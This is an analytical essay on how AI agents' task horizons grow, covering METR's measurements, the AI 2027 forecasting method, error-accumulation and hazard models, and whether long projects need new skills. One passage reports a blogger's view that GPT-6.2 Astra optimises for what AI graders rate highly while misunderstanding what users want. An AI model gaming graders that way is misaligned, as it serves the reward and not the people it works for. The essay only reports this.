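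AI task horizons have kept doubling about every four months well above 30 minutes, where the estimated difficulty of each doubling is roughly constant. This suggests that the faster pace is not due to doublings getting easier. If the estimate is right, the pace has increased because ability is rising faster, perhaps through more compute, better training or AI help with research. Each of those could continue or run out regardless of how similar long tasks are to one another.

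### Do planning and self-correction carry over?

There is a good case that some skills carry over to longer tasks. METR originally attributed many failures to agents struggling to string actions together, and a system that reliably notices and recovers from its mistakes can do so at the hundredth step as well as at the tenth. Lifland and Jurkovic cite scaled-up agent training as a possible reason for the fast 2024 trend, and suggest that long-horizon reasoning may generalize easily from short tasks to long ones.

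But if one general skill unlocks every longer task, horizons should jump when systems learn it, rather than doubling times shrinking by a steady 10%. The trend might show no sign of the jump beforehand. Gradual acceleration, with r below 1, makes more sense if planning consists of many sub-skills that systems learn at different task lengths, each of which helps somewhat with all longer tasks.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* makes the boldest claim of this kind, but only for software engineering (SWE) tasks that are cheap and easy to check and don't need many new ideas. It predicts that by the end of 2026, AI systems will have 50% horizons of years to decades on these tasks. The best reported horizon on METR's suite is about a working week. At 90% reliability, the paper predicts horizons of only hours or days.

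If the 50% horizon is 10,000 hours and the 90% horizon is 20 hours, β in METR's formula is about 0.35, compared with roughly 1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Making a task 500 times as long would lower the chance of success only from 90% to 50%, so length would hardly matter. Some other property of the task would decide the outcome, perhaps whether it contains one step the system can't do. The claim therefore supports the idea that general skills carry over to work where a program can alert the system to its errors. It doesn't show that they carry over to work without such checks, and if the claim is right, the 50% horizon is a poor guide to what anyone could safely delegate.

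### How the *AI 2027* forecast used the argument

Lifland and Jurkovic were forecasting the first "superhuman coder", an AI system that does all the coding work of an AI company's best engineer, 30 times as fast, and efficiently enough for the company to run 30 copies per human research engineer on 5% of its compute. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, calls a nice straight line "a great place for a forecast to start", and one of Lifland and Jurkovic's two methods starts from METR's line.

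The method begins with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland's central estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder would need was ten years, and Jurkovic's was a month and a half. They disagreed less about the shape of the curve. Lifland gave a 45% probability to superexponential growth, 45% to exponential growth and 10% to growth that slows down, and Jurkovic gave 40%, 50% and 10%. If growth slowed, each doubling would take 10% longer than the last.

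With these central estimates, the formula gives the following dates for reaching the required horizon:

| Shape of growth | 1.5 working months (Jurkovic) | 10 working years (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential (r = 0.9) | August 2027 | April 2028 |
| Exponential (r = 1) | December 2028 | April 2031 |
| Slowing (r = 1.1) | February 2031 | March 2039 |

The full forecast drew most inputs at random from wide ranges, added time for making the system fast and cheap, and sped up progress as AI took over more of the research. With this speedup, even the "exponential" case accelerates. The April 2025 version put the median arrival in 2027 for both forecasters. A revision in May moved Lifland's median to 2029, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2052. In AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's dates were close to the median of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when they began writing.

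The weakest part of the method was the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Lifland and Jurkovic gave ranges for the current doubling time and the required horizon, but in the April version they used a single value for how quickly doublings get shorter, which matters as much as either. They also had little reason to choose a fixed percentage over another kind of acceleration. The METR data they cited showed a doubling time of 3.5 months from 2024 onwards and seven months over the full period, which is consistent with many accelerating curves and also with a single change of pace.

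Two curves can fit the same past data almost equally well and still give very different forecasts. If doubling times start at seven months and each is 5% shorter than the last, they fall to about three and a half months after six years. A quadratic curve for the number of doublings can stay within 10% of the resulting task horizon throughout those six years. Three years later, the curve with 5% shrinkage gives a horizon 15 times as long as the quadratic's, and less than three years after that it reaches infinity, which the quadratic never does.

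A defender of the forecast can reply that the infinity is harmless, since the model stops once AI reaches the required horizon. The case for easier doublings is also stronger at long horizons, because an easy step from 100 years to 1,000 is more plausible than an easy step from one day to ten. But this supports a bend that starts later, which would make the dates later than those in the top row of the table. In a disclaimer added in December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic say that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. They also report a bug that had exaggerated how much AI speeds up research and had moved the median by about nine months.

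### The doubling difficulty growth factor

The AI Futures Project replaced this model at the end of December 2025. The new model forecasts the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. It links horizons to effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for algorithmic progress. If a new method gets the same capability from half the training compute, effective compute doubles.

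The model's version of the argument is a parameter called the doubling difficulty growth factor. It gives the increase in effective compute (on a logarithmic scale) that each doubling needs, as a multiple of what the previous doubling needed. A factor of 0.9 means that each doubling needs 10% less. This is easy to confuse with r, which is about calendar time. If g is the factor and v is the rate at which effective compute grows, then

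r = g × (v during the earlier doubling / v during the later one)

When effective compute grows at a constant rate, r equals g. If its growth slows by 10% from one doubling to the next, a g of 0.9 gives r = 1, so the trend on METR's chart stays straight even though each doubling is easier. If its growth speeds up by 10%, the same g gives an r of about 0.82. Faster compute growth can also speed up the trend when each doubling is as hard as the last.

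Separating the two requires an estimate of how fast effective compute has been growing. The AI Futures Project erred here by assuming in its model that AI systems weren't yet speeding up research enough to matter. It explains in its August 2026 update that this assumption would make the model underestimate how much effective compute lay behind recent gains in horizons. The model would then treat each doubling as needing less effective compute than it did, add AI's future help with research on top, and predict an automated coder too early.

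The dates also depend heavily on the factor. According to METR, varying it moves the predicted arrival of the first automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and there is little data on what its value should be.

### The forecasts against results so far

A simple check is to run the *AI 2027* formula forward from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon of 59 minutes, with the same starting doubling time of 4.5 months and no speed-up from AI research.

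| Model and release | Steady doubling, 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter | Reported horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 2.3 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 3.9 hours | 4.3 hours | 4.8 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 16 hours | 31 hours | about 40 hours |

The first two reported values come from METR's original suite, and the last treats Faisal's "working week" as a 50% horizon on the newer suites. GPT-5 matched both curves, which hadn't yet separated after five months, so its result was no evidence for acceleration and not much evidence against the forecast's central settings. By GPT-6 Astra, the accelerating curve is closer to the reported value. But steady doubling every 3.4 months would give exactly 40 hours, and the original estimate of 4.5 months was only a compromise between faster recent trends and slower long-run ones.

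In September 2025, Rein told AXRP that he guessed, with very low confidence, that the trend was still exponential, with a four-month doubling time. He said METR had first fitted only models from 2024, which gave a four-month doubling time, and had added older models afterwards. He thought fitting separate lines to 10 or 15 points was "pretty sketchy". Epoch later ran a larger comparison of curves and couldn't single out one shape of acceleration either.

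The *AI 2027* team has also graded its own scenario, which moves faster than the forecast's central settings. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that events were going roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario. By August, the AI Futures Project put the figure at 70 to 90%, depending on how it chose and combined measures. Between the two gradings it dropped some old predictions and changed how it estimated AI's effect on research, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that events sped up. The grades show that the scenario was too fast overall but not badly so, which is creditable for such a specific forecast. However, they also cover things like revenue and public attention, and they don't test whether doublings get easier.

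The team's forecasts moved earlier in 2026, mostly for reasons unrelated to the shape of the curve:

| Forecaster | Median for an automated coder, December 2025 | Median, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 |
| Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland had both cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, Kokotajlo had also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one. Asked why the two forecasters differ, the AI Futures Project attributed the difference largely to intuition, since Kokotajlo feels that progress in coding agents, if extrapolated, leads to an automated coder in 2027 or 2028. He also reasons that AI only needs a horizon long enough that it will keep growing ahead of whatever tasks come next.

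In August the AI Futures Project's medians moved slightly earlier, but its method changed a great deal. The project no longer relies on horizons alone, partly because people disagree so strongly about how superexponential horizon growth should be, and partly because it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. It now gives the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and also uses the leading AI company's revenue.

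The uplift method extrapolates uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1 means no help. Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in spring 2028. The inputs are uncertain. In Anthropic's staff surveys, average estimates rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but a METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low. Still, the result depends much less on whether growth is superexponential, and the horizon and revenue methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo is somewhat more confident because the methods agree, though he chose the inputs to all three.

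These dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no pauses or government limits. Lifland also keeps his own forecast later than the model's, to allow for mistakes and for shortages of training data. His earlier model had forecast a superhuman coder in December 2028, when his own median was 2030, and by August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate.

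## How errors add up over a long task

Horizons can double at a steady pace even if long tasks never get easier. The simplest explanation is that a longer task has more steps that can go wrong, so a system that makes mistakes half as often can complete about twice as many steps before a mistake becomes likely.

### From step accuracy to task length

Suppose a task has n steps, an AI system gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the result. The system then completes the task with probability pⁿ. Setting this to one half gives the length at which it succeeds half the time:

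n = ln(0.5)/ln(p)

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When errors are rare, the 50% horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the horizon at both 50% and 80% success.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) derives this formula and uses it to argue that short benchmarks can make progress look slower than it is. If a system's step accuracy rises from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75%, it seems to be levelling off on a test of single steps, but the length of task it can complete doubles each time.

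On this account, the doubling time depends on how quickly the error rate falls. If the error rate halves every four months, the horizon doubles every four months and r stays at 1. For r to fall below 1, each halving has to take less time than the one before. If r stayed constant below 1, the horizon would become infinite by a fixed date, which would require an error rate of exactly zero by then.

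Agents can also complete longer tasks by repairing their mistakes. If an agent fixes 90% of its errors before they do damage, its horizon is ten times as long as it would be without repair. Raising that to 95% doubles the horizon, because it halves the share of errors left unrepaired. Growth speeds up when agents start to get better at repair, but if the unrepaired share then halves at regular intervals, growth is exponential with a shorter doubling time, rather than superexponential.

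A floor on the error rate would end the trend. Suppose a system's errors fall from 1% per step towards a floor of 0.1%, and the part above the floor halves every four months. The first doubling of the horizon takes 4.7 months, the second 5.7 and the third 10.3. A fourth doubling is impossible because the horizon can't exceed 693 steps. Measured doubling times have shortened since 2024, so if there is a floor, error rates probably aren't close to it yet.

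### Ord's constant-hazard model

Real tasks don't come in equal steps, and METR measures them in human time. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, adapted the argument by assuming that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work, as measured by how long that work takes a person. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

success = exp(−kt)

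where k is the hazard rate, meaning the risk of failure per minute for an agent that hasn't failed yet. Radioactive atoms decay by the same law, and an agent's 50% horizon is its half-life, ln(2)/k. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. This explains why an agent with a one-day horizon can't simply work for two days. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

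Because the formula has only one parameter, it fixes the ratios between an agent's horizons, which METR's two-parameter curve allows to vary. For every agent, the 80% horizon must be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322, times the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon must be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and 50% horizon of 59 minutes give a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The model also explains why METR found almost the same doubling time for the 50% and 80% horizons, since halving k doubles every horizon.

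The formula fit people less well. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. From that, a constant hazard predicts about 6% success at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at recovering from earlier mistakes. He also pointed out that mixing testers of different ability would produce the same pattern even if each had a constant hazard.

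The formula's rough fit to AI agents doesn't prove that errors accumulate step by step. The post *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* explains the data about as well by treating a task as an opponent whose strength is its length, much as chess ratings treat players. In the usual form of such ratings, a system with horizon h completes a task of length t with probability h/(h + t), which is METR's curve with β = 1. The 80% horizon is then exactly a quarter of the 50% horizon. This account assumes that longer tasks are harder, but not that they consist of steps over which errors accumulate.

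### What Claude Opus 4.5's wider gap means

Claude Opus 4.5 was a poorer fit for the constant-hazard model. On METR's original suite, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*). The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.09. A constant hazard would have put the 80% horizon at 93 minutes.

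A wider gap means that the chance of success depends less on length. With a half-life of 4 hours 49 minutes, Opus 4.5 should have completed 94% of 27-minute tasks, and the fitted curve gives 80%. It also did better on very long tasks than a constant hazard allows. Several different kinds of behaviour could cause this:

- The agent runs most of its risk early on, while it is working out what to do, and becomes less likely to fail as it goes.
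- Tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty, so the agent finds some short ones hard and some long ones easy.
- The agent fails a fixed share of tasks for reasons unrelated to length, such as misreading the instructions.

The last of these can produce a large gap even at a low failure rate. An agent that fails 16% of all tasks outright and otherwise has a constant hazard would have a ratio of 0.09, the same as Opus 4.5. These errors barely shorten the 50% horizon, but they make high reliability impossible until developers remove them.

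Part of the gap may also be a measurement artefact, because successes on long tasks can lower a model's fitted 80% horizon, and the original suite had few tasks in the relevant range. One model's ratio is therefore weak evidence about how agents fail.

### Does the risk of failure fall as a task goes on?

Hamilton (2026) tested this by refitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change over the course of a task:

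success = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the time scale and κ sets the shape. When κ = 1, the formula is the same as Ord's. The hazard falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. The estimated κ was below 1 for every AI model, and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest ones. For people it was about 0.37, so their risk of failure was even more concentrated at the start.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted the result and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate. He was still puzzled by Opus 4.5. He had expected its κ to be close to the human value because its gap was wide, and its ratio of 0.09 does imply a κ of about 0.48, but Hamilton's estimate was similar to those for other AI models. This may be partly because Hamilton had rerun the analysis on newer METR data.

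κ hardly changed as models improved, which matters more for the trend. Better models had a lower hazard throughout the task, but the hazard did not fall more steeply as the task went on. With κ fixed at 0.6, halving the hazard at every point multiplies the horizon by 3.2, instead of by 2 as it would if the hazard were constant. Growth is faster, but each halving has the same effect, so if errors decline at a steady rate, the horizon still grows exponentially. A change in κ could make growth depart from that exponential. At the human value of κ, each halving of the hazard would multiply the horizon by 6.5.

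κ may not describe what happens within a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half, with a constant hazard within each task. It fails 27% of tasks in the first hour. After 16 hours, almost all the surviving runs are on the easier tasks, and the agent fails only about 4% of those in the next hour. The combined hazard falls steeply even though the hazard within each task stays constant. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

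In OpenAI's October data on its own research tasks, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks. A constant hazard implies that they would complete about 21% of tasks twice as long, but they completed 35%. OpenAI also reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for its inference and serving systems. Such large differences between tasks could make success rates fall more slowly with task length, even if the hazard stays constant during each task.

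Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that no amount of data on single attempts can show whether the hazard changes during a task, because a curve like METR's with β of 1 or less is always consistent with a constant hazard inside each task. Repeated attempts at the same task can help, because if the hazard is constant within each task, two attempts at a task of length t both succeed exactly as often as one attempt at a task of length 2t. This holds however much tasks differ, provided the mix of difficulty is the same at every length. If the hazard falls during a task, the single-attempt length with the same success rate is longer than 2t, and if the hazard rises, it is shorter.

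Zhao applied this test to METR's public data and found no AI model with clear signs of a falling hazard. Results for the five strongest models on the original suite pointed to a rising hazard, even when he compared only attempts from different batches. The evidence was weaker on TH1.1, where results for three of the five strongest models pointed to a rising hazard, and the effect disappeared when he used only tasks that METR had timed people doing.

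These results depend on assumptions that can't be tested with METR's data. Zhao's most important assumption is that a long task behaves like a short one that continues for longer. The data would look the same if tasks instead became harder for AI faster than they became longer for people. He therefore treats the results mainly as a reason to doubt the claim of falling hazards, and recommends testing agents on the same task at several lengths.

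Repeated attempts also show that many failures aren't random slips. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría which found that requiring four successes in a row shortened the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.4, whereas a constant hazard within each task would shorten it by a factor of four. Nguyen and Fithian also found that repeated runs usually all succeed or all fail. An agent often fails a task again for the same reason, and much of that may be due to poor judgment rather than carelessness.

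### Testing execution on its own

Sinha and colleagues isolated slips by giving models a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model receives one or more of the words, looks up their values and adds them to a running total. Adding turns or giving more words per turn makes the task longer.

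The first tests used models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, which answered directly with one word per turn. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. If step accuracy had stayed constant, it would have had to be about 95.5% or lower to cause this drop. It started higher, so the models were getting worse as they went. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, though the task required the same knowledge.

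The models' own mistakes caused part of this decline. Sinha and colleagues replaced the record of earlier turns with an artificial one containing a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free record, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this "self-conditioning" and suggest that it happens because models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more. Making models larger didn't remove the effect, and asking them to check their answers helped only partly.

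Reasoning models largely avoided the problem in this test. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models stayed equally accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. RL may have trained them to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern. Or they may have stayed accurate because the system deleted their reasoning from earlier turns, so they approached each turn afresh. Removing earlier turns from the context also helped models without reasoning.

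An agent that doesn't compound its own mistakes can complete much longer tasks with the same basic accuracy, so reducing this compounding has plausibly contributed to the faster growth of horizons since late 2024. But developers can remove the effect only once, and doing so would lengthen horizons without making later doublings any quicker.

Reasoning also greatly increased how much models could do in a single turn. Answering directly, even the largest models couldn't add more than about six numbers reliably. The researchers then looked for the longest list that each reasoning model could add with at least 80% accuracy:

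| Model | Steps in one turn at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

By the formula above, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 steps. A person who needs ten seconds to look up and add each number would take six hours to finish the list. GPT-5's 50% horizon on METR's tasks was shorter, at 2 hours 17 minutes. The comparison is rough, partly because a model can add a list in separate chunks. Still, it suggests that by August 2025 errors in carrying out a known plan were no longer the main limit on the best models' horizons.

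*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) later tested other tasks at varying lengths, comparing three shapes for the decline in success across 10,664 runs. Geometric decay, which results from a constant chance of failure per step, fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the rest, strong models stayed almost perfect up to a critical length and then failed abruptly. The type of task mattered almost as much as the model. None of the three shapes allows the chance of failure per step to fall during a task, so the comparison can't rule that out, but it does show that a constant chance describes many simple tasks well.

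### Is reliability catching up?

Up to 2025, the 80% horizon doubled at about the same rate as the 50% horizon, so the gap between them didn't close. The later version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) gives doubling times of 204 days for the 80% horizon and 207 days for the 50% horizon. The 80% horizons are four to six times shorter, which puts them 2 to 2.6 doublings behind. If that ratio holds, 80% reliability on tasks of a given length comes 14 to 18 months after 50% reliability when horizons double every seven months, but only seven to nine months after when they double every 3.6 months.

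The 80% and 50% horizons have also grown at similar rates in more recent figures. By 8 May 2026, the longest 80% horizon METR had recorded was 3 hours 6 minutes and the longest 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, a ratio of at most 0.19. That is higher than Opus 4.5's ratio and lower than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Since Claude 3.7 Sonnet's figures in March 2025, the longest 80% horizon had doubled about every 3.9 months and the longest 50% horizon every 3.5 months or less, though METR had changed its task suite in between.

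In spring 2026, the median expert on a Forecasting Research Institute panel forecast an 80% horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR's May figure was already 91% of that. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.2 months, the horizon would reach about 11 hours by the end of December, so the forecast was far too low unless progress at 80% reliability almost stopped.

Reliability may be falling behind on real work. The main evidence is Naam's finding that 80% horizons on OpenAI's internal tasks grew slowly from June to October. It is also unclear how well anyone can measure an 80% horizon. Zhao cites an analysis by Moss in which the figure changes about tenfold depending on whether it describes a task of typical difficulty or the average over easy and hard tasks of the same length.

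Marcus objects that 50% success is a low bar, since reliability is generative AI's central weakness, and that there is no horizon data at 95% or 99%. METR expects horizons at higher success levels to follow a similar trend, but says that measuring one at 99% would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. Until then, estimates depend on the assumed curve. For a system with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the curves give:

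| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 160-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 13 hours | 35 minutes | 6% |
| METR's curve with β = 1 | 10 hours | 24 minutes | 20% |
| Weibull with κ = 0.6 | 6 hours | 2 minutes | 20% |

The last two curves give similar results for very long tasks but differ twelvefold at 99%. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve was the better fit for seven AI models and METR's curve for the other seven, so the data don't strongly favour either.

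If these shapes stay fixed, all the horizons double at the same pace. Marcus's objection then affects when AI becomes reliable enough for a given job, but not whether the doubling time changes. At 3.6 months per doubling and a constant hazard, the 99% horizon would reach a working week about 22 months after the 50% horizon does. Under the Weibull curve, the gap would be about three years.

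## The argument that longer tasks need new kinds of skill

Fewer errors per step lead to longer horizons only if long tasks consist of the same kinds of steps as short ones. Many critics of horizon forecasts doubt that they do. Fixing a known bug takes careful reasoning and accurate typing. Running a six-month research project also takes a sense of which questions are worth asking, and the ability to notice in week three that the plan from week one was wrong. If AI systems gain these abilities more slowly than they gain accuracy, doublings will eventually take longer, which puts r above 1. In steps, the argument is:

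- A month-long project is more than a string of hour-long tasks. Whoever does it has to choose goals, learn on the job, keep track of what has already failed, and judge the work before any result is in.
- Developers' current methods teach these skills poorly, because RL works best where a program can check answers quickly, and feedback on these skills is slow or unclear.
- Doublings should therefore slow down once these skills decide whether a task succeeds.

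Steve Newman made an early version of this case in 2025, in Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. He pointed out that METR's tasks are tidy, isolated projects with clear success criteria and leave out the "squishy" skills people use at work. He compared AI progress to Wright's law, under which the cost of making a product falls at a predictable rate as production grows. The rate differs between products. Wind turbines, for example, have become cheaper more slowly than solar panels. AI systems might likewise improve steadily at many kinds of work, but more slowly at some than others.

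Later critics have added to the list of missing skills. Lee notes that workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks, that goals change as people work, and that colleagues may disagree afterwards about how well a job went. Marcus objects that a software engineer's real job may be to oversee projects lasting months or years. Nathan Witkin goes furthest, arguing in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark is almost no guide to whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Most of these objections concern how well METR's chart represents real work today, and they could all be correct without the doubling time changing. Only Newman's comparison is directly about rates of improvement.

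### What METR's tasks leave out

Kwa and colleagues acknowledged from the start that their tasks differ from real work, and Witkin builds on their list of differences. A program scores every task, so few tasks are open-ended or call for value judgments. No task involves cooperating or competing with anyone. Few require the agent to conserve a limited resource, and few have severe consequences for mistakes.

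Kwa and colleagues also rated the messiness of their tasks on a 16-point scale. Second Thoughts reports that the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Within this range, results were fairly similar for tidier and messier tasks. This suggests that moderate messiness doesn't slow progress much, but the argument is about projects at the messy end of the scale, where METR had no tasks.

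METR's comparison of outside contractors with its own staff gives a rough measure of how much learning on the job speeds up work. The staff were 5 to 18 times faster, which equals 2.3 to 4.2 doublings. An AI system that starts every task without such experience lacks this advantage, and that matters more on projects long enough for a person to learn along the way.

Some real jobs may be hard for AI for reasons other than their length. METR notes that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs. Price should roughly track the hours an engineer needs, so this result is hard to reconcile with success falling smoothly as tasks get longer. The METR researcher who wrote the note says he still doesn't know the reason.

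He also explains why METR's tasks are likely to overstate what AI systems can do elsewhere. Developers can train a model on any task that a program can grade. To avoid the overstatement, METR would have to build gradable tasks more realistic than the developers' own training tasks, which is hard.

Training on graded work may even improve some skills much less than others. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. He also finds it very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. This is one blogger's judgment, based partly on early users' reactions, but one would expect this pattern if training rewards graded results and teaches little about unstated goals.

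### How a lagging skill would bend the trend

Suppose an agent can fail a task in two ways, by making an error in carrying out the work or by making a bad judgment about what to do. If both risks are constant throughout the task, they add up:

1/H = 1/E + 1/J

Here E is the horizon the agent would have with perfect judgment, J is the horizon it would have with perfect execution, and H is its actual horizon. Let E start at 44 hours and double every 3.6 months, the latest reported pace. Let J start at 400 hours and double every seven months.

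| | Now | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution alone (E) | 44 hours | 450 hours | 4,500 hours |
| Judgment alone (J) | 400 hours | 1,310 hours | 4,310 hours |
| Actual horizon (H) | 40 hours | 330 hours | 2,200 hours |
| Doubling time of H at that point | 3.8 months | 4.1 months | 4.8 months |

After a year, the horizon is 330 hours instead of the 400 that steady 3.6-month doubling would give. The difference is about a quarter of a doubling, which is too small for METR to detect. Even after two years, when bad judgment causes half of all failures, the doubling time is under five months. It then rises towards seven months and levels off, so r is above 1 only during the transition.

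H would stop growing only if judgment did not improve at all. If J stayed at 400 hours, H could never exceed 400 hours, or ten working weeks. Few critics claim that AI judgment has stopped improving, so the realistic version of the argument is that growth in H will gradually shift to a slower pace.

The example also shows why a steady trend so far is weak evidence against the argument. As long as execution errors cause most failures, the measured horizon grows at almost the same rate however slowly judgment improves. Testing the argument requires tasks that depend mainly on judgment, or results from real projects.

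### Three replies

One reply is that earlier parts of the trend needed new skills too. Writing a working script requires planning, and debugging a large program requires using tools and recovering from failed attempts. Agents struggled to string actions together in early 2025, yet reported horizons have grown about 40-fold since. Nguyen and Fithian also found that some doublings are much harder than others, and horizons kept growing quickly through a hard stretch.

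One reply to the prediction that doublings will slow down is that long projects do need new skills, but developers will teach them in time to avoid a slowdown, as they did before. The weakness of this reply is that AI systems learned the earlier skills on tasks with quick, clear feedback. If that feedback is what made the skills learnable, past success is little evidence that AI systems can learn skills without it.

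Evidence on cost gives this reply some support. If agents were making up for missing skills through endless trial and error, their cost relative to human workers should rise with task length. Redwood Research finds no such rise in METR's data. The cost of an agent's successful run, divided by the cost of human work on the same task, hasn't increased at successive frontier models' 50% horizons, and it is no higher for longer tasks than for shorter ones. However, the comparison covers only tasks that agents completed, so it leaves out any task that needs a skill they lack altogether.

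Another reply is that people rarely do long projects alone, and AI systems needn't either. A manager can split a year's work into pieces and give them to many agents, each of which needs only a short horizon. If this works, the premise that a long project is more than a string of short tasks is wrong. It does work for some projects, such as translating a large program file by file, but in others much of the difficulty is in choosing the pieces and noticing when they don't fit together.

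Someone still has to split up the project. If a person does it, the agents' horizon hasn't grown, though the agents may be very useful. If an AI system does it, that system needs one of the new skills. METR also warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. Even if an agent needs help half as often, it will probably fail in more complicated ways, and a person will take longer to fix each failure.

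A third reply is that tools can do much of what critics expect training to do. An agent with searchable notes can look up what it tried last week, and one with access to a company's messages and old code can find out much of what an experienced employee knows. This is an objection to the premise about training, because developers could provide the missing abilities without teaching them to the model.

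Marcus thinks much recent progress has come from tools of this kind, such as code interpreters, automatic verification and the software around the model. He means this as a criticism of claims about the models themselves, but if he is right, horizons can grow without better training. Notes are most useful for remembering facts and failed attempts. They help less with choosing a goal, because even a complete record of twenty failed experiments doesn't determine which experiment to run next.

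### METR's tests of judgment

In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that depend on judgment and matter for automating AI research. Newsroom America describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

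Both tasks test the skills that are missing, according to the argument. Designing an evaluation requires deciding what is worth measuring, and it can take months to find out whether the design was any good. A philosophical argument has no answer key. METR had already used similar material in September, in its pre-release testing of Claude Opus 5.5. The five tasks included a dataset of rated conceptual arguments called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (METR, 2026).

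The low scores show that models are behind in these areas, but the argument holds only if they are also improving slowly. The limited evidence on evaluation design suggests they are not. METR describes the best models of a year ago as "clearly below the bar" and newer ones, such as Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar". The bar must be lower than what METR's staff would find useful, since no design reached that level. Still, if training hardly taught this skill, it should not have improved this much in one year.

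These ratings can't be converted into a doubling time, because the distance between two verbal grades is unknown and neither grade corresponds to a number of human hours. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short, but said that a fuller understanding will take much more work.

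### Returns to spending on the NanoGPT speedrun

Another way to test for missing skills is to give an agent increasing resources for one open-ended problem and see when it stops making progress. In July, METR (2026) introduced the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and an agent achieve the same improvement. People achieve more than the agent only above that budget, which includes wages, the cost of running the agent and the cost of experiments.

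METR tried its new metric on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Contestants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, in 82 recorded steps. METR interviewed two prolific contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind recent records. Both methods gave an estimate of about 16 hours of human work for each 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that most of that time went into ideas that didn't work.

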